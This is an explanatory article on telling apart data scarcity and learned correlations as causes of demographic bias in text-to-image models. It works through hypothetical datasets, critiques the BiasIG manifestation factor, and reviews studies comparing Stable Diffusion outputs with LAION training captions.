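# Data Scarcity or Learned Correlation: Diagnosing Bias in Generative Models and Choosing a Remedy

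## Two explanations for a biased output, and how they differ

Text-to-image models are generative models that produce a picture from a written description, or prompt. A prompt such as "a person" doesn't specify sex, age or race, but when researchers generate hundreds of pictures from one such prompt, most of them usually show the same kind of person. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures with two commercial systems, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, using four such prompts, including "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of each system's pictures showed people who looked white. Gemini's pictures skewed towards women and GPT's towards men.

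If someone runs the prompt "a rich person" a thousand times and the model draws a member of group A in 800 of the pictures and a member of group B in 200, two explanations are common. One is scarcity, meaning that B makes up a small part of the training data whatever the context, so the model seldom draws B for anything. The other is a learned association, a link the model makes between a group and a role, quality or setting because the two occur together in the data. In that case, B may be common in the training images overall but not in the ones about wealth. Anyone who wants to repair the model would like to know which explanation holds, but the 800-to-200 split is consistent with both.

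### How a model comes to have a default person

Developers train text-to-image models on very large collections of captioned images. The open Stable Diffusion models, for instance, were trained on LAION, a family of datasets containing image–caption pairs from the web, with billions of pairs in the larger versions. In training, the developer adds noise to an image and adjusts the model until it can remove the noise using the caption as a guide. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, leaving an image that fits the prompt.

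The model approximates a conditional distribution, meaning how likely each image is given a caption. It can learn associations with group even if nobody labels the people in the images by group. If 80% of the training images with "rich" in the caption show members of A, a model that fits its data well will draw a member of A about 80% of the time for "a rich person". Real models often produce outputs more skewed than the matching training data, which researchers call bias amplification. The arithmetic below ignores amplification and assumes the model reproduces its training proportions exactly.

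Researchers test generative models for bias with two kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt ("a nurse") doesn't name a group, so it shows which group the model depicts by default. An explicit prompt ("a male nurse") names one and tests whether the model can depict it in that context. A model may draw women for nearly every neutral nurse prompt and still produce a convincing male nurse on request, so a skewed default alone doesn't show that the model is unable to depict other groups.

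### Counting groups, and what to count against

Generated pictures carry no record of anyone's group, so researchers run a classifier over them and count its labels. If it labels eight out of ten faces as male, they usually report a male share of 0.8. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, checked this practice against thousands of generated faces that people had labelled by hand. A gender classifier with about 97% accuracy still misestimated the true share by about 5% of its value, partly because mistakes on a large group outnumber mistakes on a small one. Suppose 800 pictures show A and 200 show B, and the classifier is right 97% of the time on either group. It mislabels 24 pictures of A as B and 6 pictures of B as A, so it counts 782 pictures of A instead of 800.

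An error of that size cannot turn an even split into 80 to 20, but it can easily hide a small improvement. Teo and colleagues point out that some published gains from debiasing methods were smaller than the measurement error they found. Newer checks of the tools are fairly reassuring. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that FairFace, a widely used classifier, correctly identified race in 95–96% of generated faces and gender in more than 99% when the prompt had specified the group.

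The labels record how a person looks to an observer, and observers differ. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) asked two people to label race or ethnicity in 648 images from a web dataset. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, barely higher than the agreement between people and the automatic classifier. Claims about racial shares in a model's output are therefore less reliable than claims about apparent gender.

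Measuring bias requires both an accurate count and a reference distribution, the group proportions that the evaluation treats as correct. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes studies that aim for equal shares from studies that aim to match real-world statistics such as a census. The same output can be biased against one reference and unbiased against the other. If 80% of the rich people a model draws belong to group A, that share is 30 percentage points too high against equal shares. But it matches reality exactly if members of A make up 80% of the rich, and it is too low if they make up 90%. The right reference depends on what the pictures are for, which no experiment can settle. The examples here use equal shares, a target of 0.5 for each group.

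### Two measures

*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure for each explanation that researchers can compute from a labelled dataset. The paper studies CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but its definitions for data do not depend on the model.

Representation bias is the gap between a group's share of the data and a chosen target share. Let s<sub>k</sub> equal 1 when an image shows group k and 0 when it does not, and let π<sub>k</sub> be the target share for that group. Then

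$$\text{Representation bias} = \max_k \; \left| \pi_k - \mathbb{E}[s_k] \right|$$

where the expectation is simply the group's share of all images, and the maximum picks out the group that lies furthest from its target. Context plays no part in it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave π open on purpose, since the desirable proportions may vary with the use.

Association bias is the difference between groups in how often a role or quality goes with them. Let y<sub>r</sub> equal 1 when an image shows role or quality r. Then

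$$\text{Association bias} = \max_{k,r} \; \left| \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 0] \right|$$

For two groups, A and B, and one quality, wealth, association bias is the absolute difference between the fraction of A's images that show wealth and the fraction of B's images that do. It needs no target share. A dataset can have a thousand images of A for every image of B and still have an association bias of zero, as long as the same fraction of each group's images show wealth.

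### Three datasets

Three hypothetical training sets each have 1,000 images with "rich" in the caption and 1,000 with "poor". They differ only in who appears in the images.

| | Rich images (A / B) | Poor images (A / B) | A's share of all images | Representation bias | Association bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 800 / 200 | 800 / 200 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dataset 2 | 800 / 200 | 200 / 800 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
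| Dataset 3 | 950 / 50 | 650 / 350 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.47 |

Dataset 1 has scarcity but no association. A fills 1,600 of its 2,000 images, a share of 0.8, which is 0.3 above target. Half of A's images show wealth (800 of 1,600) and so do half of B's (200 of 400), so association bias is zero. Dataset 2 has 1,000 images of each group, so it has no representation bias, but 80% of A's images show wealth against 20% of B's, a difference of 0.6. Dataset 3 combines scarcity and association. A again has 1,600 images, and 950 of them (about 59%) show wealth, compared with 50 of B's 400 (12.5%), a difference of about 0.47.

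Given the prompt "a rich person", a model trained on Dataset 1 and a model trained on Dataset 2 both draw A 80% of the time, so generating more pictures from that prompt won't distinguish them. They differ only on "a poor person", where the model trained on Dataset 1 still draws A 80% of the time and the model trained on Dataset 2 draws A 20% of the time. Balestri's audit used only prompts without any context, so its results don't show what caused the white default it found.

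Audits that vary the context have found both patterns. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that the image generator Flux-1 drew mostly White people for both high-income and low-income occupations, much as a model trained on Dataset 1 would. *GLEaN* (2026) found a pattern closer to that of Dataset 2 in SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, where prompts such as "welfare recipient" were associated with darker skin and white-collar professions with lighter skin. These findings describe outputs and don't by themselves establish that the training data have the same patterns.

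Large web datasets probably look most like Dataset 3. Girrbach and colleagues labelled nearly 200 million people detected in LAION-400M, which originally held 400 million image–caption pairs. They found an imbalance in group shares, with 42% appearing to be men, 35% women, and the rest unclear or mixed. They also found an association between men and crime-related words, because men's share of the people in images with such captions is 57% higher, in relative terms, than their share of the whole dataset.

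Association bias starts from the group and measures how many of A's images show wealth, whereas a user of an image generator starts from the context and sees how many pictures of rich people show A. In Dataset 2 the gap is 0.6 in both directions. In Dataset 3 association bias is 0.47, but A's share falls only from 95% under "rich" to 65% under "poor", a gap of 0.30. Both gaps are zero when group and context are independent. Otherwise they can differ, so a figure from an audit of outputs is directly comparable with a figure from the training data only if both use the same direction.

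### A rare combination and a correlation can be the same thing

Dataset 1 and Dataset 2 each contain 200 images of rich members of B. Judged by that cell of the table alone (one group in one context), rich members of B are scarce in both datasets. In Dataset 2, wealth also correlates with A. Both descriptions of Dataset 2 are correct because, when the totals for each group and each context are fixed, removing images from "rich B" is the same as strengthening the correlation between wealth and A.

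This makes the distinction between "too little data" and "a learned correlation" less sharp. The same difficulty arises with classifiers. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines four basic problems with training data: spurious correlation (a statistical link that the model should not rely on for the task), imbalance among attributes, imbalance among the classes to be predicted, and missing attributes. Of the twelve real datasets it classifies, six have more than one of these problems. Waterbirds, a standard test set for spurious correlation in which the kind of bird goes with the kind of background, has the first three. Its most common combination of bird and background makes up 73% of the 4,795 training images, while its rarest has 56 images.

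Dataset 1 and Dataset 2 differ in the rest of the table, where B is rare among the poor in one and common among the poor in the other. A diagnosis therefore needs at least two contexts and depends on all four cells together.

### Three senses of scarcity

"Scarcity" itself covers several conditions, and they need not occur together.

Representation bias measures whether a group has a low share of the training data. This share matters directly for an image generator, because a model that reproduces the proportions in its data will draw a group with a 20% share about 20% of the time. It matters less directly for classifiers. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed increasing portions of a disadvantaged group from classifiers' training data, sometimes the whole group, and tested the results on unaltered data. Underrepresentation did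 less harm than the literature usually assumes, while wrong labels combined with features that reveal group membership could do far more. A classifier can still be accurate for a rare group if the same features predict the answer for everyone. A generator given a neutral prompt has to produce the proportions themselves, so the finding can't be extended to generators without further evidence.

A group or concept can also have a low absolute count, meaning too few images for the model to learn what it looks like. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated this minimum for particular people's faces and art styles in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*. They compared hundreds of names that appear at different frequencies in the training data of Stable Diffusion models, and found that recognisable imitations began at between 200 and 600 images. In a training set of 2.3 billion pairs,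 600 images is about one in four million, so a tiny share can be enough. A whole demographic group may well need more, because it varies more than an individual or a style. But most groups in web data are far above such a minimum. Girrbach and colleagues put the White share of detected people at about 28%, and the share of the next largest group, Black people, at about a quarter of that, which is still some 14 million detected people.

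The third condition is an empty combination, where the group and the context each appear in the training data but never together. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tested this with coloured handwritten digits. Every digit and every colour occurred somewhere in training, but the researchers made some pairings rarer than others or left them out. A diffusion model still drew the requested pairing almost every time when the counts were unequal, but it got most requests wrong when pairings were missing.

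A group can have millions of images in a dataset and still rarely appear with many concepts. In LAION-400M, non-white groups make up a small share of the images but have very large counts. When Girrbach and colleagues tried to relate racial bias in models to the data, their results were inconclusive because too few concepts occurred often enough together with non-white people.

### Two families of remedy

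Rebalancing changes the training data by adding new images, removing existing ones, or weighting images so that some count for more in training. Group balancing does this until each group has its target share, while joint balancing also makes group and context statistically independent. In Dataset 3, a developer can balance the groups by giving each image of A a weight of 0.625 and each image of B a weight of 2.5, so that both groups come to 1,000. Association bias stays at 0.47 because the fraction of each group that appears rich has not changed. The model would now draw A for 83% of rich people and B for 68% of poor people, whereas before it drew mostly A for both. Group balancing has removed the scarcity and made the association more visible in the model's output. Joint balancing would make all four combinations of group and context equal in size, but each of the 50 images of rich members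 of B would need a weight of 10.

Training data may not always need to be divided equally. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of a simple classifier for 117,649 ways of dividing training data among four cells. Equal cells gave an accuracy of 0.921. The best tenth of the divisions reached at least 0.918, and some of these were quite unequal. They measured accuracy, though, and a generator with acceptable accuracy on explicit prompts could still produce lopsided output when the prompt leaves an attribute unspecified.

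Disentanglement changes the model rather than the data. It aims to represent factors such as group and wealth separately, so that changing one doesn't affect the other. The word "rich" should change a person's clothes and house but not their group. Gaudi and colleagues do this during training by adding a penalty whenever the model links factors that should be independent. Other methods edit a trained model, for instance by removing the component of a word's numerical representation that points towards one gender.

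Even with perfect disentanglement, the developer would still have to set the group proportions separately, though disentanglement should at least make that easier. In Dataset 1, group and wealth are already independent, so a perfectly disentangled model trained on it would still draw A 80% of the time. With Dataset 3, if A's overall share stayed the same, disentanglement would lower A's share from 95% to 80% among the rich and raise it from 65% to 80% among the poor.

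*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for social bias in image generators, states that bias from data scarcity requires more diverse data and that bias from a learned correlation requires disentanglement algorithms. This rule looks sensible for Datasets 1 and 2. Dataset 3 needs either both remedies or a joint one, and joint balancing fits the rule badly because it removes a correlation by changing the data. These results apply to four-cell tables and a model that copies them faithfully. Trained networks may keep an association after it has been removed from the data, or fail to separate two factors that almost always appeared together in training. The rule therefore needs to be tested in experiments where researchers change the data or the training method and measure how the generated images change.

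## BiasIG: diagnosing the cause from paired prompts

Choosing a remedy requires knowing the cause of the bias, but most commercial developers don't publish their training data. BiasIG uses only generated pictures. Luo and colleagues give a model opposed prompts, such as "a rich person" and "a poor person", and compare the groups that appear in the pictures for each. If the same group is over-represented under both prompts, they infer that other groups were scarce in the training data. If a group is over-represented under one prompt and under-represented under the other, they infer a learned correlation.

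The method predates the 2026 paper. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *FAIntbench*, with 2,654 prompts and seven models. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) expanded it to 47,040 prompts and eight models in *BIGbench*. BiasIG has the same number of prompts, the same models and the same scores as BIGbench, and adds the explicit rule for matching remedies to causes.

### From prompts to group shares

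The prompts cover 179 occupations, eleven kinds of social relation (such as husband and wife, or doctor and patient) and twelve pairs of opposed characteristics, including rich and poor, honest and deceitful, and diligent and lazy. About one prompt in ten is neutral, and the rest are explicit, meaning they name a sex, a race or an age group. Each model generates eight pictures per prompt, or about 376,000 in all.

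A vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) then labels the sex, race and age of the most prominent person in each picture. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on 195,028 labelled photographs of faces, which raised its accuracy on race from 74.3% to 98.6%. Its average accuracy across the three attributes was 97.9% on 1,000 generated images that ten people had also labelled. Those people chose the correct labels by majority vote and discussed the close cases, so the figure measures agreement with a consensus, not how often individual observers would disagree about someone's race.

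The scores are also stable. BiasIG's diagnostic score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed between 0.640 and 0.642 as the number of pictures per prompt varied from one to sixteen. Labelling errors and chance are therefore unlikely to be the method's main weakness. The harder problem is inferring a cause from group shares.

Luo and colleagues define two modes of bias. In "ignorance", a model keeps drawing the same dominant group whether the prompt is favourable or unfavourable, which they attribute to severe underrepresentation of other groups in the training data. In "discrimination", a model links favourable prompts with some groups and unfavourable prompts with others, which they attribute to differences in how often groups and attributes occur together in the training data. Both terms describe patterns in the output, not intent.

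### The manifestation factor

BiasIG combines the evidence from the paired prompts into a manifestation factor, η, between 0 and 1. A value near 0 indicates ignorance, and a value near 1 indicates discrimination.

The calculation takes one group and one pair of prompts at a time. Let p be the group's share of the pictures for the favourable prompt and q its share for the unfavourable prompt. Let p′ and q′ be the matching shares in the reference distribution. The pair receives a weight

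$$\alpha = k\left[(p-p')^2 + (q-q')^2\right]$$

where k is a coefficient that sets how much the pair counts. Because the formula squares the deviations, a deviation of 40 percentage points counts sixteen times as much as one of 10 points.

The factor starts at 0.5. If the group is above its reference share for one prompt and below it for the other, the formula adds α. If the group is above its reference for both prompts, or below it for both, the formula subtracts α. If either share equals its reference exactly, the factor doesn't change. The researchers repeat this for every group and every pair, calculate separate factors for sex, race and age, and take a weighted average. (The equations in FAIntbench and BIGbench have the plus and minus signs the wrong way round, although the text of both papers describes the rule correctly. The equation in BiasIG matches the text.)

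Suppose a model draws group A for 80% of rich people and 20% of poor people, and the reference is 50% for both. The deviations are +0.3 and −0.3. With k set to 1, the weight is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the formula adds it to the factor because the deviations have opposite signs. Group B's deviations are −0.3 and +0.3, so B adds another 0.18. The factor rises from 0.5 to 0.86, which indicates discrimination.

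### The same pictures under different references

That example used the proportions of Dataset 2 from the previous section. The table below applies the published formula to all three datasets, again for a model that copies its training proportions exactly, with one pair of prompts and k set to 1.

| | A's share, rich / poor | η if the reference is 50% | η if the reference is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
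| Dataset 1 | 80% / 80% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Dataset 2 | 80% / 20% | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Dataset 3 | 95% / 65% | 0.05 | 0.59 |

With a reference of 50%, the formula works as intended on Datasets 1 and 2. It classifies Dataset 1, which has only scarcity, as ignorance, and Dataset 2, which has only an association, as discrimination.

Dataset 3 has both, and its diagnosis depends on the reference. With a reference of 50%, A's share is 45 points too high for the rich and 15 points too high for the poor. Both deviations are upward, so the result is ignorance. With a reference of 80%, A's share is 15 points too high for the rich and 15 points too low for the poor, so the result is discrimination. Under BiasIG's rule, a developer with the same pictures would therefore collect more diverse data if the chosen reference were 50%, but look for a disentanglement algorithm if it were 80%.

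Rewriting the weight shows why this happens. Let m be the average of the two deviations and d half the difference between them, so that the deviations are m + d and m − d. Then

$$\alpha = k\left(2m^2 + 2d^2\right)$$

When both prompts have the same reference, m is the distance between the group's average share and the reference, and d is half the gap between the group's shares under the two prompts. The term in m reflects how over-represented or under-represented the group is across both prompts, and the term in d reflects how strongly its share depends on the prompt. The formula adds the two terms and gives the total a single sign, which is negative when m is larger than d in absolute value and positive when d is larger.

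For Dataset 3, d is 0.15 and its term is 0.045 under either reference. Against 80%, m is zero and the formula counts the 0.045 towards discrimination. Against 50%, m is 0.30 and its term is 0.18, so the formula counts the whole 0.225 towards ignorance. The formula therefore treats a 30-point gap between rich and poor as evidence that the model ignores the prompt. For the same reason, Dataset 3 scores 0.05 against a 50% reference, lower than the 0.14 of Dataset 1, which has no gap.

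More generally, when two prompts share a reference, the formula indicates discrimination only if the reference lies between the two output shares. For Dataset 3, the reference would have to be between 65% and 95%. Dataset 2's 60-point gap would also count as ignorance against a reference of 90%, because A's share is below 90% for both the rich and the poor. Reporting the two terms separately would avoid the problem, since d doesn't depend on a shared reference.

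Giving each prompt its own reference can change the results again. Suppose A really makes up 95% of the rich and 65% of the poor, and an evaluator uses those figures as references. Dataset 3 then has no deviations, and its factor is 0.5. Conversely, a model that draws A half the time for each of two occupations would score as discriminating if A's real share were 30% in one and 70% in the other, even though the model's output is the same for both.

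BiasIG uses world population figures as its general reference and United States labour statistics for sex and age within occupations. Luo and colleagues call these practical proxies and don't present them as universal targets for fairness. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) criticises fairness benchmarks in general for conflating factual correctness with normative fairness. The choice of reference figures affects how much bias an evaluator finds in most benchmarks, and in BiasIG it can also change the cause the evaluator infers.

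The effect could be large for race, because White people are a minority of the world's population. Suppose the reference for them is 20%, and a model draws them in 90% of pictures of the rich and 50% of pictures of the poor. Both shares are above the reference, so the White group's contribution counts towards ignorance despite the 40-point gap. It would count towards discrimination only if the model drew White people in fewer than 20% of pictures of the poor. The factor for race is the net result of every group's contribution, so another group could shift it towards discrimination, for instance if Black people were below their reference among the rich and above it among the poor.

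### What the eight scores support

Luo and colleagues report three scores for each model in BIGbench. The score for neutral prompts measures how closely the groups match the reference, and the score for explicit prompts is the percentage of pictures that show the requested group. For both of these scores, higher values mean less bias.

| Model | Neutral prompts | Explicit prompts | Manifestation factor |
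|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 0.64 |
| SDXL | 89.3 | 92.5 | 0.63 |
| SDXL Turbo | 87.8 | 89.0 | 0.63 |
| SDXL Lightning | 85.8 | 87.3 | 0.66 |
| LCM-SDXL | 86.9 | 88.9 | 0.63 |
| PixArt-Σ | 82.4 | 95.7 | 0.65 |
| Stable Cascade | 88.9 | 87.3 | 0.65 |
| Playground 2.5 | 84.8 | 92.3 | 0.65 |

All eight factors lie between 0.63 and 0.66, and values above 0.5 indicate discrimination. Luo and colleagues argue from this that scarcity is not the only cause. If models drew few Black people only because the training data contained few, they would draw few for favourable and unfavourable prompts alike, and the factor would fall below 0.5.

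This argument holds as long as the two prompts in a pair share a reference. If a model's group proportions never change with the prompt, they deviate from that reference in the same direction for both prompts, which can only lower the factor, apart from sampling noise. A factor above 0.5 therefore shows that the prompt affects who appears. A factor below 0.5 does not rule out a large association, as Dataset 3 shows.

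The argument also doesn't rule out scarcity as a contributing cause. A factor of 0.65 is a net figure that could come from a little discrimination and no ignorance, or from a lot of both, so it doesn't mean that associations account for 65% of the bias. It also averages sex, race and age, so it doesn't by itself show that race follows the prompt. The agreement among the eight models is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of them are distilled versions of SDXL, trained to imitate it in fewer steps.

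The wording of the prompts also complicates the diagnosis. In the prompts that Luo and colleagues released with BiasIG, a rich person relaxes in a luxurious living room or stands by a luxury car in designer clothes, while a poor person sits on a sidewalk or stands by a dilapidated building in worn clothes. Because the paired prompts differ in setting, clothing and objects as well as in the adjective, a change in the group shown might come from the word "rich", the car or the clothes. Any of these would be a learned association, but a developer who removed the link between "rich" and group could find that mentioning the car still produced the same change.

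The scores also don't show where an association came from. BIGbench attributes the bias to insufficient ethical oversight in data collection and suggests that collectors may amplify biases through subconscious stereotypes. BiasIG claims, more modestly, that the training data encode human reporting bias and social stereotypes. That is plausible, but the evidence in both papers comes from generated images, and researchers would have to examine the training data to test either claim.

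### The PixArt comparison

Luo and colleagues also use PixArt to argue that discrimination depends on the associations in the training data, not on its scale. PixArt had a much smaller training set than the other models. It has the worst score on neutral prompts, which they attribute to limited capacity, but its factor of 0.65 is similar to the other models'.

Shrinking a dataset lowers the number of images of each group, but it changes a group's share only if the developer removes some groups' images more often than others'. If a developer kept a random tenth of Dataset 3, for example, representation bias and association bias would both stay about the same. The comparison therefore can't show whether a group's low share of the images caused PixArt's bias. It could at most suggest that a low number of images was not the cause.

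Even for that purpose it is a weak comparison, because PixArt differs from the other models in many ways. Luo and colleagues tested PixArt-Σ, but *PixArt-α*, the paper that BiasIG cites for the small training set, describes an earlier version. *Advances in Diffusion Models for Image Data Augmentation* (2024) lists about 25 million training images for PixArt-α. Some come from SAM-LLaVA, which pairs pictures from a dataset made for outlining objects with captions written by a vision-language model. Such captions may link words to people quite differently from captions that people write on the web. PixArt-α also uses a different text encoder (the component that turns a prompt into numbers) from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it is fairly small, with 0.61 billion parameters according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025). For PixArt-Σ, the developers then changed the attention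 mechanism and added high-quality images for 4K output, as *Do I look like a cat.n.01 to you?* (2025) notes.

The image generation settings also differed. In BIGbench, Luo and colleagues ran PixArt at 512 by 512 pixels with 12 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 4.5, and SDXL at 1024 by 1024 with 20 steps and a guidance scale of 7. (The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers the image.) Playground 2.5 had the same number of steps and guidance scale as PixArt, and it has the second-worst score on neutral prompts. This may be a coincidence, but the experiment can't separate the effect of these settings from that of the training data.

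The size of PixArt's deficit is also hard to interpret. The neutral score measures the similarity between two sets of proportions and rescales it, so even very skewed output scores well above zero. A model that drew only women would still score about 85 when compared with an even split between men and women. The gap between PixArt's 82.4 and SDXL's 89.3 is therefore larger than it appears.

PixArt's ranking also changed between versions of the benchmark. It had the worst explicit score in FAIntbench but the best in BIGbench a few months later. Luo and colleagues used the same resolution, number of steps and guidance scale for PixArt in both, but they changed the prompts and the labelling model. The later ranking is probably more reliable, because the earlier labeller identified race correctly only 76% of the time. The reversal still shows how much a comparison between two models can depend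 on the evaluation. A better test of scale would train one architecture on random subsets of one dataset, with identical captions and settings, and measure group shares for each subset.

### Prompts that name the group

Luo and colleagues calculate the manifestation factor only from neutral prompts, which they list as a limitation. Explicit prompts, by contrast, show whether a model can draw a group in a given context at all.

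For the neutral prompt "an attractive person", for example, PixArt generated only pictures of people whom the labeller classed as White. But when a prompt combined a favourable quality with a named sex, race or age group, the picture matched the request 98.9% of the time, averaged over nine groups. If the groups count equally, PixArt would still have drawn each one correctly at least about 90% of the time, even if every error fell on a single group. So an inability to draw other groups can't explain why its attractive people are all White by default.

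If a model succeeds on an explicit prompt, two of the three senses of scarcity, a low absolute count and an empty combination, are unlikely to explain its default. A low group share could still explain it. A model trained on Dataset 1 or Dataset 2 might draw a rich member of B well on request but draw A for 80% of neutral prompts about the rich. Paired neutral prompts narrow the list of causes further.

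Failures on explicit prompts are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues treat them as bias when a model regularly overrides the requested group because the request conflicts with a learned association. But a model could also fail because it has seen too few examples of the combination, or because it mixes up the attributes of two people in one picture. In BIGbench, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 92.6% on explicit prompts about occupations but only 64.6% on those about social relations, which involve two people. Even PixArt scored only 83.3% on social relations. Luo and colleagues themselves suspect that scarcity causes these failures, specifically a lack of training images that show people from different groups together.

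In the clearest failure, none of the eight models produced correct images of "one East Asian husband with one White wife", though they could mostly draw a White husband with an East Asian wife. The reverse pairing is a useful control because it has the same two races and the same number of people. The models can evidently draw East Asian people, White people and mixed couples, but they fail at one particular assignment of race to husband and wife.

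Luo and colleagues interpret this as discrimination, partly because they say the two pairings don't differ significantly in how common they are. But the source they cite, Pew Research Center's *Intermarriage in the U.S. 50 Years After Loving v. Virginia*, reports that couples with a White man and an Asian woman made up 11% of intermarried newlyweds in the United States in 2015, while those with a White woman and an Asian man made up 4%. These figures cover all Asian Americans, and the proportions in web photographs may be different. Still, the pairing that the models can't draw is probably the rarer one in their training data too.

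A ratio of nearly three to one seems too small to explain why every model failed, unless there are very few images of the rarer pairing. The models may have exaggerated the imbalance, or they may have learned a stereotype from captions and images that have little to do with actual marriages. Counting both kinds of couple in the training data would help to decide, but Luo and colleagues didn't do this. The example fits BiasIG's two categories poorly, since a shortage of one combination is both a lack of data and a correlation between race and sex.

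Meta's commercial image generator failed in a similar way in April 2024, but without the same asymmetry. The OECD's incident record, *Meta's AI Image Generator Criticized for Racial Bias in Depicting Mixed-Race Couples* (2024), describes press reports that the tool couldn't depict an Asian man with a White woman. CNN tried both directions, and Thorbecke's *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples* reported that the tool drew two East Asian people whether the prompt asked for an Asian man with a White wife or an Asian woman with a White husband. A request for a Black woman with a White husband produced Black couples. CNN got a mixed couple only after many attempts. These results suggest that Meta's tool had a general difficulty with assigning different races to two people in one picture, whereas the open models had trouble with a specific pairing.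 An evaluator who tried only the Asian husband and White wife would have seen the same failure in both cases.

### Newer image models

The eight models in BiasIG are open models released between 2022 and 2024. Their scores may be a poor guide to current commercial generators, which have different training data and often rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. BIGbench found slightly better explicit scores in more advanced models, so newer systems may well handle requests for mixed couples better. That wouldn't necessarily change whom they draw by default, since PixArt had the best explicit score but the worst neutral one.

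Later audits have varied the context of neutral prompts without using BiasIG's factor. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday activities, objects and settings, and generated 200 images for each. The models tended to draw women in scenes of care and men in technical ones, and drew fewer women in financial activities. The gender shown therefore depended on context, as in Dataset 2, although the prompts weren't favourable and unfavourable pairs.

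In the Flux-1 audit described in the previous section, the images showed mostly White people in both high-income and low-income occupations. BiasIG's formula would probably count the White group's share as ignorance if the reference were the world population, which is the opposite of the overall result for all eight models in the benchmark.

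## Stable Diffusion and LAION: comparing outputs with the training data

Anyone who uses BiasIG has to infer what is in the training data from the generated images. This isn't necessary with the early Stable Diffusion models, because LAION's captions and image links are public. Researchers can compare the share of women among engineers in the training images with the share in the generated images. The main difficulty is that the training captions differ from the prompts that evaluators write.

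### The bias amplification paradox

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the share of women in training and generated images for 62 occupations. They wrote four neutral prompts, including "A photo of the face of an engineer" and "A portrait photo of an engineer", and generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt, or 124,000 images per model. For the training images, they searched LAION's captions for each occupation and randomly sampled 500 matches. They labelled gender in both sets with CLIP, keeping only images with a single face and a predicted probability of at least 0.9 for one gender.

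Let G be the percentage of women in the generated images for an occupation and T the percentage in the training images. Amplification is then

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

A positive value means the generated images are further from an even split than the training images are. For engineers, 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones showed women, so A is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. Averaged over occupations and prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify gender skew by 12.57 points.

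This is the paradox in the title, since it isn't obvious why a model trained to fit its data would exaggerate the proportions in that data.

The average leaves out some large changes because Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations whose skew switched direction. For example, an occupation that went from 55% women in the training data to 20% in the output would not count.

### Captions that mention gender

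The prompts were neutral, but 59.5% of the training captions explicitly indicated gender. Seshadri and colleagues found such indications in the captions of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male mechanics, presumably because people are more likely to mention what they find unusual. Captions tended to have more female indicators in occupations where women were rarer.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 mechanics in the training images are women. At those rates, 64 of the women and 560 of the men have captions that don't mention gender. Women are 20% of all mechanics but only about 10% of those with neutral captions. A model that copied its data exactly would draw 10% women for the neutral prompt "a mechanic", and an evaluator who compared this with the overall figure of 20% would report amplification.

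Engineers follow this pattern. In the training data, women make up 40% of the engineers whose captions indicate gender and 10% of the rest, which gives 25% overall. Women also make up 10% of the engineers in the generated images, so there is no amplification relative to the training images with gender-neutral captions. Smith and colleagues nevertheless use the drop from 25% to 10% as their example of amplification in their 2026 survey.

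The same occupation word can also mean different things in captions and prompts. LAION's captions for "president" include the president of a local business association and a basketball team's president of operations, whereas Stable Diffusion usually draws a head of state, often an American one.

Seshadri and colleagues dealt with these differences in two ways. They removed captions with explicit gender indicators, and they replaced the random sample with the 500 captions whose wording was most similar to the prompt. Both steps changed only the training images used for comparison, not the generated images.

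| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Random captions without gender indicators | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions without gender indicators | 4.35 | 3.59 |

They also used the original captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure is low partly because more than half the captions state the gender, and the model generated the stated gender 98.4% of the time. For captions without gender indicators, amplification was 2.05 points. That is still small, but these captions may mention clothing or activities that give the model more information than "an engineer" does.

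About two thirds of the apparent amplification therefore came from differences between the captions and the prompts. Stable Diffusion still draws nine men for every woman when asked for an engineer, but it seems to have learned that ratio from the data rather than exaggerated a milder one.

### The amplification that remains

The remaining amplification depends heavily on the prompt. For "A photo of the face of", amplification fell from 10.24 points to 1.11, which Seshadri and colleagues couldn't distinguish statistically from zero. For "A portrait photo of", it fell from 17.57 points to 8.72, so about half is still unexplained. The prompt can also reverse the skew. Most attorneys were men in the portraits, but most were women in the images of attorneys "at work". An audit that used only one of these prompts could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which one it used.

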